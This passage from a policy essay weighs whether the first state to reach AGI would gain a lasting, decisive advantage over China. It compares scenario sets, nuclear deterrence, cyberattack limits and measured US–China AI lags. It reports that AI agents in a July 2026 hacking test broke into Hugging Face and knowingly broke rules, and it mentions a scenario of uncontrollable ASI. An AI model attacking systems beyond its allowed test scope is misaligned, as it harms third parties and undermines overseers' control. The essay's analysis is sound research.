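3. Do the authors name the winner?
4. Do they assume what the rival intends?
5. Can anyone come second safely?

Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reporting on the workshop that CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office jointly held, combine three variables into a grid of 30 cells. One variable is the number of developers, which ranges from ten or more companies with similar systems, through one each in the United States and China, to a single leader. The grid does not specify whether any developers are racing.

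They also list conditions that would push the world towards one leader or many. Open release of AI models, theft, and rules against monopoly would keep developers close together. A single project might pull far ahead if it were first to automate AI research and had plenty of computing power, or if it sabotaged its competitors. Whether a first-mover advantage arises therefore depends on these conditions.

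The choice of which cells to write up reintroduces the race. The scenario set skips the stage at which AI merely equals people, on the grounds that AGI would be "highly transitory and unstable" and that running many copies at high speed would soon produce ASI. Aschenbrenner's argument relies on the same step to get from the race for AGI to the decisive power of superintelligence. Skipping that stage excludes the world in which several countries have AGI for years and none gets much further, where coming second would probably matter least.

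In the scenarios with controllable ASI, whoever has it has "effective omnipotence" over anyone who does not. In the Hyperpower scenario, there is a single ASI, and its owner uses it to build even better AI and undermine competitors. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not specify the owner, which could be an American or Chinese company or government, an international organisation acting for several governments, or someone else.

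In Hypercompetition, two or more developers reach ASI at about the same time. Several have the resources to build it, important designs are stolen, and no developer is confident enough in its lead to attack the others. War is a serious danger, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota think a stable balance between two ASI powers is possible even if one is slightly ahead. A country in second place is therefore safe only if it also has ASI.

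The authors do not expect people to be able to control ASI, particularly if it arrives soon. They included scenarios in which people do control it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that outcome. In their Rogue ASI scenario, reckless developers who hope to win the race outcompete cautious ones, but no human wins because no one can control the ASI. They also mention, mostly in notes, a version of their scenario about advanced AI short of AGI in which governments jointly hold capabilities at that level.

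The phases in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* come closer to a race. They begin with the United States and China both pursuing AGI, so China's intent is fixed from the start. They also measure progress by who has AGI, which implies a finish line, although the scenarios do not assume that a lead automatically brings power. The paper ends with recommendations on how to compete with China and, where possible, cooperate with it.

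In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), CNAS instead introduces the assumption before its scenarios begin, by listing the strategic advantage of the United States, particularly over China, as one of three national interests. It warns that pursuing this interest could produce a dangerous race in which developers neglect misuse and control, but also that a pause until every such risk is solved could harm the country. The scenarios themselves are about the AI market, such as whether a few companies will dominate it. They assume that leading American systems will be capable of "powerful AI" within three to five years. CNAS defines this by what a system can do, whether or not it is the best in the world, so the definition doesn't depend on a race. None of the scenarios examines whether the lead is worth having.

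Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a pair of scenarios about global AI leadership. The company introduces it by saying that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as the Chinese Communist Party, and that there is only a limited time to set the terms of the competition. Anthropic sells AI, so the paper is best read as advocacy.

Not every scenario depends on a race. The Centre for Future Generations includes a story called Plateau, in which AI hits technical limits and never becomes general, so nobody can reach AGI first. The UK Government Office for Science made geopolitical context one of the five axes of its 2023 set, along with matters such as capability and safety. Its stories, with titles such as "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "AI Disappoints", were about how AI would affect people's lives by 2030, and they involved no contest between two states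 for AGI. Civil servants could use them to plan for a wide range of AI futures without assuming a race.

The essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* goes furthest in treating the assumptions as open questions. Its scenarios vary by whether progress accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy or catching up is slow and costly, and whether China is truly racing for the frontier or putting its resources elsewhere. These three questions, with two answers each, give eight possible worlds, as many as RAND's grid. The essay supports using AI to extend American advantages over China, but it leaves open what China wants and whether a follower can catch up, which most of the other sets settle early.

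In the table, "unclear" means that the basic design of the set does not settle the answer.

| Set | Finish line | Decisive prize | Named winner | Assumed rival intent | Safe second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | AGI | Yes in The New '90s, doubtful elsewhere | The United States or China, depending on the story | Yes, in the racing half | In no story, though the authors think it possible |
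| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | ASI | Yes, if people can control it | Left open | In some stories, but not in the grid | Only with an ASI of one's own |
| CNAS, on superpowers | AGI, perhaps hard to observe | Not automatic | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| CNAS, on AI markets | None | A possible shift in the balance of power | None, but an American lead is a stated aim | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | Superintelligence, in some worlds | Depends on how easy copying is | Unclear | No, it is one of the questions | More likely if copying is easy |
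| Government Office for Science, 2023 | None | None for a state | None | Unclear | Unclear |

The column on rival intent matters most to an official who wants to test a policy, such as relaxing safety rules so that American developers can move faster. He can use RAND's grid to see what happens if the United States races and wins, races and ties, or races and loses control of the technology, but not what happens if it races when China is not racing. In that case the United States would have taken on the extra risk for nothing, and might have persuaded China to start racing.

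## Whether the first state to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage

RAND's New '90s scenario assumes weak adversaries, but defending premise 2 of the race argument requires showing that AGI would make them weak. China has a large economy and nuclear weapons, and a state with AGI would have to overcome both to achieve dominance.

Supporters of the premise have proposed many routes to a decisive advantage. Amadori and colleagues list several from RAND and Aschenbrenner, including new weapons of mass destruction, defences that would make an enemy's nuclear missiles useless, cyberattacks that would remove its ability to retaliate, and "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information untrustworthy. Automated industry could also let one country's economy outgrow all the others.

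### Wonder weapons

Mitre and Predd use "wonder weapon" to mean a military capability that emerges suddenly and is decisive for whoever has it first. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave the example of software so good at finding holes in an enemy's defences that one cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to launch its own. He also asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans.

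Before a new weapon can decide a war, its design has to work outside a simulation. The state then has to make the weapon in quantity and train its forces to use it before its rival finds a way to counter it.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from a design to a working force. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon supposes that AGI has a brilliant idea for drone swarms. People would still have to set up factories and make thousands of small decisions about production and tactics, and the organisations involved would want different things and withhold information from each other. Software avoids much of this delay because copying it costs almost nothing, which makes Mitre's example more worrying than a new aircraft or missile would be.

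Rivals also develop countermeasures. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025), a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides countered drones with jamming and simple netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AGI would have to keep replacing its equipment and could fight only as fast as its factories could supply it.

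Better judgement does not guarantee victory either. The best rock-paper-scissors player in the world wins only a third of the time against someone who chooses at random, and generals can be unpredictable too. Weisiger gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which relied on deceiving the Allies about the main attack. If the Allies had seen through the deception sooner, they could have cut off the German army. AGI might have identified this plan as the best available, but it would still have been risky.

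Mitre told the senators that, judging by the history of military innovation, adopting a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. If so, a country could reach AGI first and lose the advantage to one that reorganised its armed forces faster.

### Why nuclear weapons are the main obstacle

Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the central effect of nuclear weapons, which is that a state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. He takes this point about nuclear weapons from Schelling. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the US population. Before 1945, a determined major power could have overrun such a country unless another major power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and still cannot safely invade.

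To dominate a nuclear power, a state with AGI would have to destroy almost all of that power's nuclear weapons before launch or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks neither is likely. He uses "AGI" broadly, to cover everything from current models to superintelligence, so his argument does not assume that AI progress will stop soon.

### A first strike against submarines and mobile missiles

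To disarm a rival completely in a first strike, an attacker would have to:

1. find every missile submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of warheads at about the same time;
2. keep track of them until its own weapons arrived;
3. destroy them all; and
4. prevent the rival from launching in the meantime.

AI would probably help most with finding targets, because that requires combining data from sonar, satellites and other sensors. Edward Geist, whose 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* Fearon draws on, argues that this problem may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer. Fearon argues that the attacker could never be confident of success, because thousands of uncertain steps have to go right at the first attempt and nobody can rehearse them against the real target. His argument does not depend on Geist's stronger claim, and a computationally intractable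 problem can still have approximate solutions that are good enough in practice.

Even an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of a rival's six submarines at sea would destroy all six only about 74% of the time. A single surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

A defender can also make its nuclear deterrent harder to defeat. Fearon suggests decoys, weapons hidden on the seabed or in orbit, and missile submarines in lakes that enemy submarine hunters could not reach, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defences. These measures would take time and money, and some would be dangerous in themselves. Fearon accepts that states could restore deterrence through an arms race that raised the risk of war.

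Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, thinks an attacker might need only to find a few submarines and hit everything else quickly. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast, or weapons dropped from orbit, could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while the defender's leaders would need 15 minutes or more to assess the attack and order a response. This argument is serious for a country that keeps most of its missiles in silos, but weaker for one that sees the danger coming, because it can send more submarines to sea or keep bombers in the air.

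### Missile defence

An attacker can usually add missiles and decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors. Aschenbrenner, as Amadori and colleagues quote him, expects robot factories to overcome this disadvantage by producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The defence would still have to detect each warhead, tell it from decoys, predict its path and hit it. Fearon notes that the path is hard to predict for hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre in flight, and for weapons that travel part of the way in orbit. But the most likely failure is that the warhead does not come by missile. A state that feared a perfect shield could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, or release underwater drones near its ports. Drug smugglers regularly get past governments that try hard to stop them, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields there.

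Fearon considers a first strike and missile defence separately, but an attacker could use both. In Pimpale's view, missile defence makes a first strike viable because it can stop the weapons that the strike misses. Suppose a country has 400 warheads and a first strike destroys 95% of them, leaving 20. If the defence has a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, it stops all 20 only about 12% of the time. If the chance is 99%, it stops all 20 about 82% of the time.

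The combination therefore makes the plan less implausible but not safe. In the better case, the attacker still has nearly a one-in-five chance of losing a city or more. Assuming independence is also generous in one respect, because a single flaw in the defence could let many warheads through at once. The attacker would also have to trust the 99% figure without ever having faced a real nuclear attack.

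### Cyberattack and what tests of AI hacking show

A cyberattack could in principle disarm a rival without an explosion. The attacker would have to get into the systems that control the rival's nuclear weapons, remain undetected, disable them all at once, and then follow up before the rival repaired the damage. Fearon thinks that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would then have to attack physically or overthrow the government. Getting into the systems is also hard, because states already keep many of them off outside networks (air-gapping) and could do so more strictly.

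Weisiger says that AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, did cross one, probably on USB drives. But it set back only one plant, and Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. A disarming attack would have to succeed against every important system within a short time.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test AI models for hacking ability, for example by having them find flaws in programs and work through simulated company networks. These tests are good evidence about whether a model can carry out a particular kind of attack and how much human help it needs. They are much weaker evidence about war between states, because the targets are usually simpler than a military network and often have nobody defending them.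 In a war, the defender would also have AI looking for weaknesses and repairing them, so the outcome would depend on the difference between the two sides, which a score for one model cannot measure.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. It is also evidence that AI agents can break into a real company's systems. But Hugging Face is a far easier target than a nuclear command system, and it was able to report the attack within days.

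Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, and Weisiger observes that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society as people once feared. AGI might make cyberattacks more effective. The most worrying possibility is that one state alone temporarily gains the ability to remove every intruder from its own networks and shut down its enemy's command systems. Fearon accepts that this could greatly strengthen conventional operations in the short run, but says he does not know whether it is realistic.

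### Routes that nobody foresees

All these objections concern weapons that people can already imagine, but a superintelligence might think of others. Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They add that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

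Fearon compares this style of argument to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, no countermeasure is ever enough, and there is nothing to discuss. He prefers to ask what AGI could not do. It could not travel faster than light, predict the result of a general's private coin toss, or reliably forecast events that depend on a huge number of interactions that nobody can observe.

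He makes one large exception. He has no answer if AGI could control the minds of officers or leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most urgent problems. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, but persuading an officer to disarm his country would be much harder than winning an argument. Weisiger thinks no perfect message exists that would turn people against their core interests, and that people who suspected AGI propaganda might resist more strongly.

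Rendall and colleagues are right that nobody can rule out an unforeseen route. But their comparison does little to support premise 2, because gorillas who somehow created humans would not have gained an advantage over other gorillas. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, since they think the real question is whether humans would remain in control at all. The more powerful a system must be to defeat nuclear deterrence, the harder it is to assume that its owner would control it. Relying on unforeseen powers to defend premise 2 therefore makes it harder to defend premise 5, that speeding up carries an acceptable risk.

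### Advantages that fall short of domination

Even a partial advantage could be valuable. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects that the first states to exploit AGI on the battlefield might win territory in a similar way, against states without nuclear weapons or nuclear states that cared less about the territory. In his example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, AGI-enhanced targeting could help disable American forces in the region early on.

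One model treats a crisis between nuclear powers as an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side with the stronger army does not automatically win, because a country that cares more about the outcome may bid higher. AGI would strengthen a country's army without changing how much each side cared. On this view, getting AGI first would help the United States less in a dispute over Taiwan than one would expect from comparing American and Chinese forces.

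Three other things limit the advantage of reaching AGI first. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders once more than one state had it, because attackers would have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. Weisiger thinks the gap between armies that use AI well and those that do not would grow, but that much of the benefit of speed would arrive well before AGI. If so, an advanced army without AGI would be less far behind than talk of a first mover suggests. Finally, a state that can win a battle cannot necessarily rule the country afterwards.

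Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. Besides better technology, Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. Mateusz offers an opposite case, the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. This is not strong evidence either, because no modern state has much to gain from subduing them.

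These arguments support a weaker version of premise 2, in which the first state to reach AGI could win some wars it would otherwise lose, and bargain better, but probably could not dominate a well-armed nuclear rival. This version gives a state a reason to want AGI early, but it does not justify accepting almost any risk to be first, because the state that comes second can still defend itself.

### Economic growth

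A state might also win without fighting, by becoming much richer than everyone else. It would have to automate most work, including physical work, and then find enough energy, materials and machines to keep growing. Its rivals would have to grow much more slowly, even though they could buy its products and copy its methods. It would then have to turn its wealth into power over them.

More than half the experts in a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The economy could speed up similarly if its physical limits were overcome. Sceptics, including Fearon, answer that even the best ideas have to go through procurement and production.

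The advantage a state gains from faster growth depends on how much faster it grows than its rival. If two economies start equal, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 5%, the faster one takes about 15 years to become twice as large. At 30% against 5%, it becomes twice as large in just over three years and ten times as large in about eleven. The argument that the first state to reach AGI would dominate depends on growth rates roughly like the second pair, sustained for a decade, with little of the growth reaching the rival.

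Even large economic gains from AGI might not produce a decisive military advantage. South Korea's economy is already dozens of times larger than North Korea's, but Seoul still has no safe way to conquer the North. Fearon concludes that even massive growth would not give a country a meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, at least in the classical sense of being able to take its territory.

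An AGI lead could produce lasting dominance even over a nuclear power, most plausibly through economic and political pressure. Nuclear weapons protect a country from invasion, but not from economic failure or from its own people losing faith in the system. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads in 1991 and collapsed anyway. A far richer state could also draw away its rival's allies and trading partners. This would be slower and less certain than conquest, and the rival's domestic politics would matter as much as the leading state's AI.

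### The American nuclear monopoly

The nearest historical case of a state reaching a decisive technology first is the US nuclear monopoly, which lasted from the summer of 1945 until August 1949.

The American nuclear monopoly did bring benefits. The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. Between 1945 and 1947 the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million, and the bomb made its leaders less anxious about the large Soviet army in Europe. The bomb also made the American promise to defend Western Europe, given in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, more credible.

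The American monopoly on atomic weapons won little from the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the talks ended without agreement. In 1946 Moscow opposed the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces cut the land routes to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, but the aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade.

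A state can have a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense without using it, but the American military's own estimates suggest that the United States under Truman lacked one. The country had only nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947. In May 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself force a surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

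Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly today would let a state win its everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. The US experience as the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 supports his view. If the United States reached AGI first, it would also face a harder opponent than it did in 1945, because China already has nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union then did not.

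AGI could be more powerful than the atomic bomb because an AI system that did AI research could increase its owner's lead, whereas atomic bombs did not help to design better ones. The lead would also be easier to use, because a state can copy software in minutes, while the United States needed years to produce enough plutonium for a large arsenal.

The American nuclear arsenal passed 1,000 warheads in 1953 and 18,000 by 1960. If the Soviet Union had still had no bomb in 1960, the American advantage might well have been decisive. But the American monopoly ended after four years, when the arsenal was still too small to test whether a monopoly would be decisive.

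## How long a lead in AI would last

Recent tests suggest that the United States leads China in AI by four to eight months, whereas its nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Supporters of premise 3 of the race argument, that the first state's advantage lasts, therefore need to show either that the lead will grow as AI approaches AGI or that a few months will be enough to make it permanent.

### How rivals catch up

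The easiest way to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. In a 2017 paper, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson argue from cases like this that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its followers too.

A rival can also learn a lot just from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares this to the four-minute mile, because rivals try harder once they know that someone has reached a goal. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's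 program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months.

Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, whether they move to the leader or to the follower. Ho estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring may therefore help the leader more than the follower.

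Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Ho guesses that distillation lets a developer match a leader with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Distillation works badly for much smaller models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80% on a hard mathematics competition. Of the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, the largest scored 73% and the smallest 29%.

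Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could erase a lead at once. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fit on a portable hard drive at one byte each. Arbel and Tokson think that the networked data centres of private companies are easier to break into than the classified facilities that hold nuclear secrets. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model, and might not know how to build the next one. But a stolen AGI could help to build its own successor, so theft threatens a lead in AGI more than it threatens a lead in today's models.

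Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download them, and the developer cannot take them back. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so American developers can study Chinese methods too. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up war rooms to work out how DeepSeek had built it. A third country that downloads an open-weight model becomes a fast follower at very little cost.

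### What keeps a leader ahead

Computing power is much harder to copy than an idea. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a developer with more of it can test more ideas. Even a follower that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Ho concludes that copying and distillation together probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap.

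Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips. Both technologies depend on factories, huge investment and skills that workers cannot easily write down. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its methods spread through papers, staff and public access to models. But the best AI chips are made with those same lithography machines, which China cannot buy, so an AI lead also depends partly on equipment that does not spread quickly.

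American export controls are meant to preserve the hardware advantage. Ho expects the controls and the slow growth of Chinese chip production to keep the gap in AI from narrowing much over the next two or three years. He is less sure about the longer term, because Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or eventually make better ones. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening. Arbel and Tokson, however, think o1 showed that better methods could substitute for some computing power, which gave Chinese developers a chance to innovate instead of following.

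A leader can also keep its best systems to itself. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026. The company launched it six weeks later. Secrecy stops rivals from distilling a model and from seeing proof that its methods work. It also costs an AI company the income from selling access, so a government that wanted a long lead might have to pay for the secrecy or order it.

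### What the measurements show

Testers usually measure a follower's lag by taking its best model, finding when a leading developer first released one as good, and counting the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI estimates how far behind open-weight models are with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score and adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, compared with its October 2025 estimate of about three months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures are imprecise because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6 with a range of 148 to 159. This overlaps the range for GPT-5.5, which began at 155.

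The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but some Chinese companies also keep models closed. Epoch AI compared models by country and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured hacking ability separately. It concluded that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. On a set of 70 tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had released in June, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks. In one, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take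 a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gave this result less weight because it has few such networks.

Estimates of the lead depend heavily on the choice of tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so developers could not have trained on those. V4 Pro did well on mathematics competitions but much worse on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a lag of about six months overall and four on hacking, in line with AISI's result.

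In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on several important benchmarks and seemed to have nearly closed the gap. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as evidence of how quickly an American lead can shrink.

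*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on a target in 41 exercises, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible explanation for the gap. That is plausible, because American companies block many hacking requests in their public models, which leaves rivals fewer answers to copy.

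In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on hacking. In September the lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Both lags are longer than Epoch AI's general average in May, but they cover particular skills, so they don't show that the overall lag has grown.

The true American lead is probably somewhat longer than these measurements suggest. Companies often have better models than they have released, and testers mostly measure the gap from release dates. Public benchmarks may also make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the measurements could overstate the lead in one respect, because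 outsiders who run Chinese models on third-party servers may get worse results than the developer would.

A planner also needs a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 reached a level the leader had reached 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier, but that Chinese developers would need eight to nine months from the launch of Mythos Preview to match that model. The forecast assumes that past rates of improvement continue.

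### How much stronger the leader is

How far ahead a lead of *L* months puts a state depends on how fast AI improves. If AI's capability doubles every *d* months, the leader's AI is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival's. The table applies this formula to several leads and doubling times.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
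| 7 months | 3.4 times | 11 times | 128 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The four-month column is close to the current pace. METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled human would need. That length has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, a leader four months ahead might have a model that can finish 16-hour tasks when its rival's can finish eight-hour ones. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a similar pattern in hacking, where task length doubled every 5.7 months and open models were 5.7 months behind, or one doubling.

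A model that can do tasks twice as long is more useful, but it does not make its owner twice as powerful. It would hardly let one nuclear power dominate another, and the rival would have an equivalent model a few months later.

The one-month column describes what might happen if AI did most AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner had this scenario in mind when he wrote that a lead of months could be decisive. He suggested that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, making algorithms about 100,000 times as efficient, or doubling their efficiency roughly every three weeks. Although he measures the efficiency of algorithms rather than the length of tasks, the arithmetic is the same, and a four-month lead would mean a more than 40-fold advantage.

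Whether such a lead would last depends on what happens after the acceleration. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, and each developer's AI starts to double in capability every month once it can take over research. By the time the follower reaches that point, the leader is 16 times ahead. If the rapid growth continues for both, the leader stays 16 times ahead. If each developer's rapid growth lasts only six months, the follower catches up four months after the leader's growth stops. In that case, the leader is at least eight times ahead for only a little over four months, and would have to turn that advantage into lasting power in that time. Software might be ready by then, but new factories and weapons probably would not.

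In both cases the follower stays exactly four months behind the leader until the rapid growth ends. The lags that Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI measure could therefore stay the same while the leader's advantage became enormous. Officials watching for this danger should pay at least as much attention to how fast the leading models are improving as to how many months behind their rivals are.

Arbel and Tokson expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems start to improve themselves, because they predict that diminishing returns and shortages will make growth level off. They acknowledge that competitors would not catch up soon if growth continued exponentially. In support of their prediction, they point out that developers have so far had to multiply their resources for each equal step of improvement.

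Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI could speed up its own progress, by improving algorithms, designing better chips and helping to manufacture more of them. Better algorithms would spread fastest because they need no new factories, though researchers would still need computing power to test them. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding tools may already have started this process. They also report other analysts' view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

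The evidence so far suggests that the feedback from using AI in AI research is real but weak. In April 2026, Ho of Epoch AI judged the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". He expected that to change within a few years, and thought the gains could then widen the gap between leaders and followers even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. Followers will also have AI to help them. Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's best public model on one test of writing efficient code for AI chips, a skill useful in research, according to scaling01. Present evidence does not support Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months is decisive, but it does not rule out the claim becoming true, possibly with little warning.

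### Whether using AI matters more than inventing it

Even a country that stayed ahead in building AI could fall behind in using it. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from technologies useful in almost every industry were those that spread them most widely through their economies. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. In the 1980s Japan overtook the United States in several electronics industries, yet computers spread further through the American economy. Ding attributes much of the difference to education that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant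 ones.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND say they think the United States has a narrow and fragile lead over China in developing AI but is in a weaker position in using it in the economy and the armed forces. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has factories that run without human workers. American national-security agencies buy technology slowly and do not get early access to the best models. Kahl and Mitre doubt that moving first would be decisive as advanced models become easier to obtain.

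If Ding is right, a country that takes ten years to put AI to use throughout its economy loses little by starting seven months late, and may avoid some of the leader's expensive mistakes. In an opinion piece for Asia Times, Jan Krikke compares AI to electricity, which nobody owned and which transformed economies only after decades of engineering.

Ding's argument doesn't show that China will win. He has also argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than its research record suggests, which fits poorly with Kahl and Mitre's picture. Robots in factories are evidence for Kahl and Mitre's view, but they are little evidence of how well hospitals, small firms or the army will use AI.

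The larger difficulty is that his cases are about economic growth over decades, so they offer little evidence about a military surprise, such as software that could disable an enemy's command systems within a week. Adoption is also slow partly because too few people know how to use a new technology. Unlike electricity or machine tools, AGI could do some of the skilled work itself, including training engineers.

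Foreigners were also able to buy or copy the technologies in Ding's cases. If the first state to reach AGI kept it secret, other countries could not spread it through their economies until they stole it or built their own.

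## Whether China is racing to AGI

Premise 4 of the race argument is that a rival is racing to AGI or soon will be. The scenario sets' authors can answer critics by saying that they did not invent the race and are only describing what Beijing intends. This is the main defence of the scenario sets, and it depends on premise 4.

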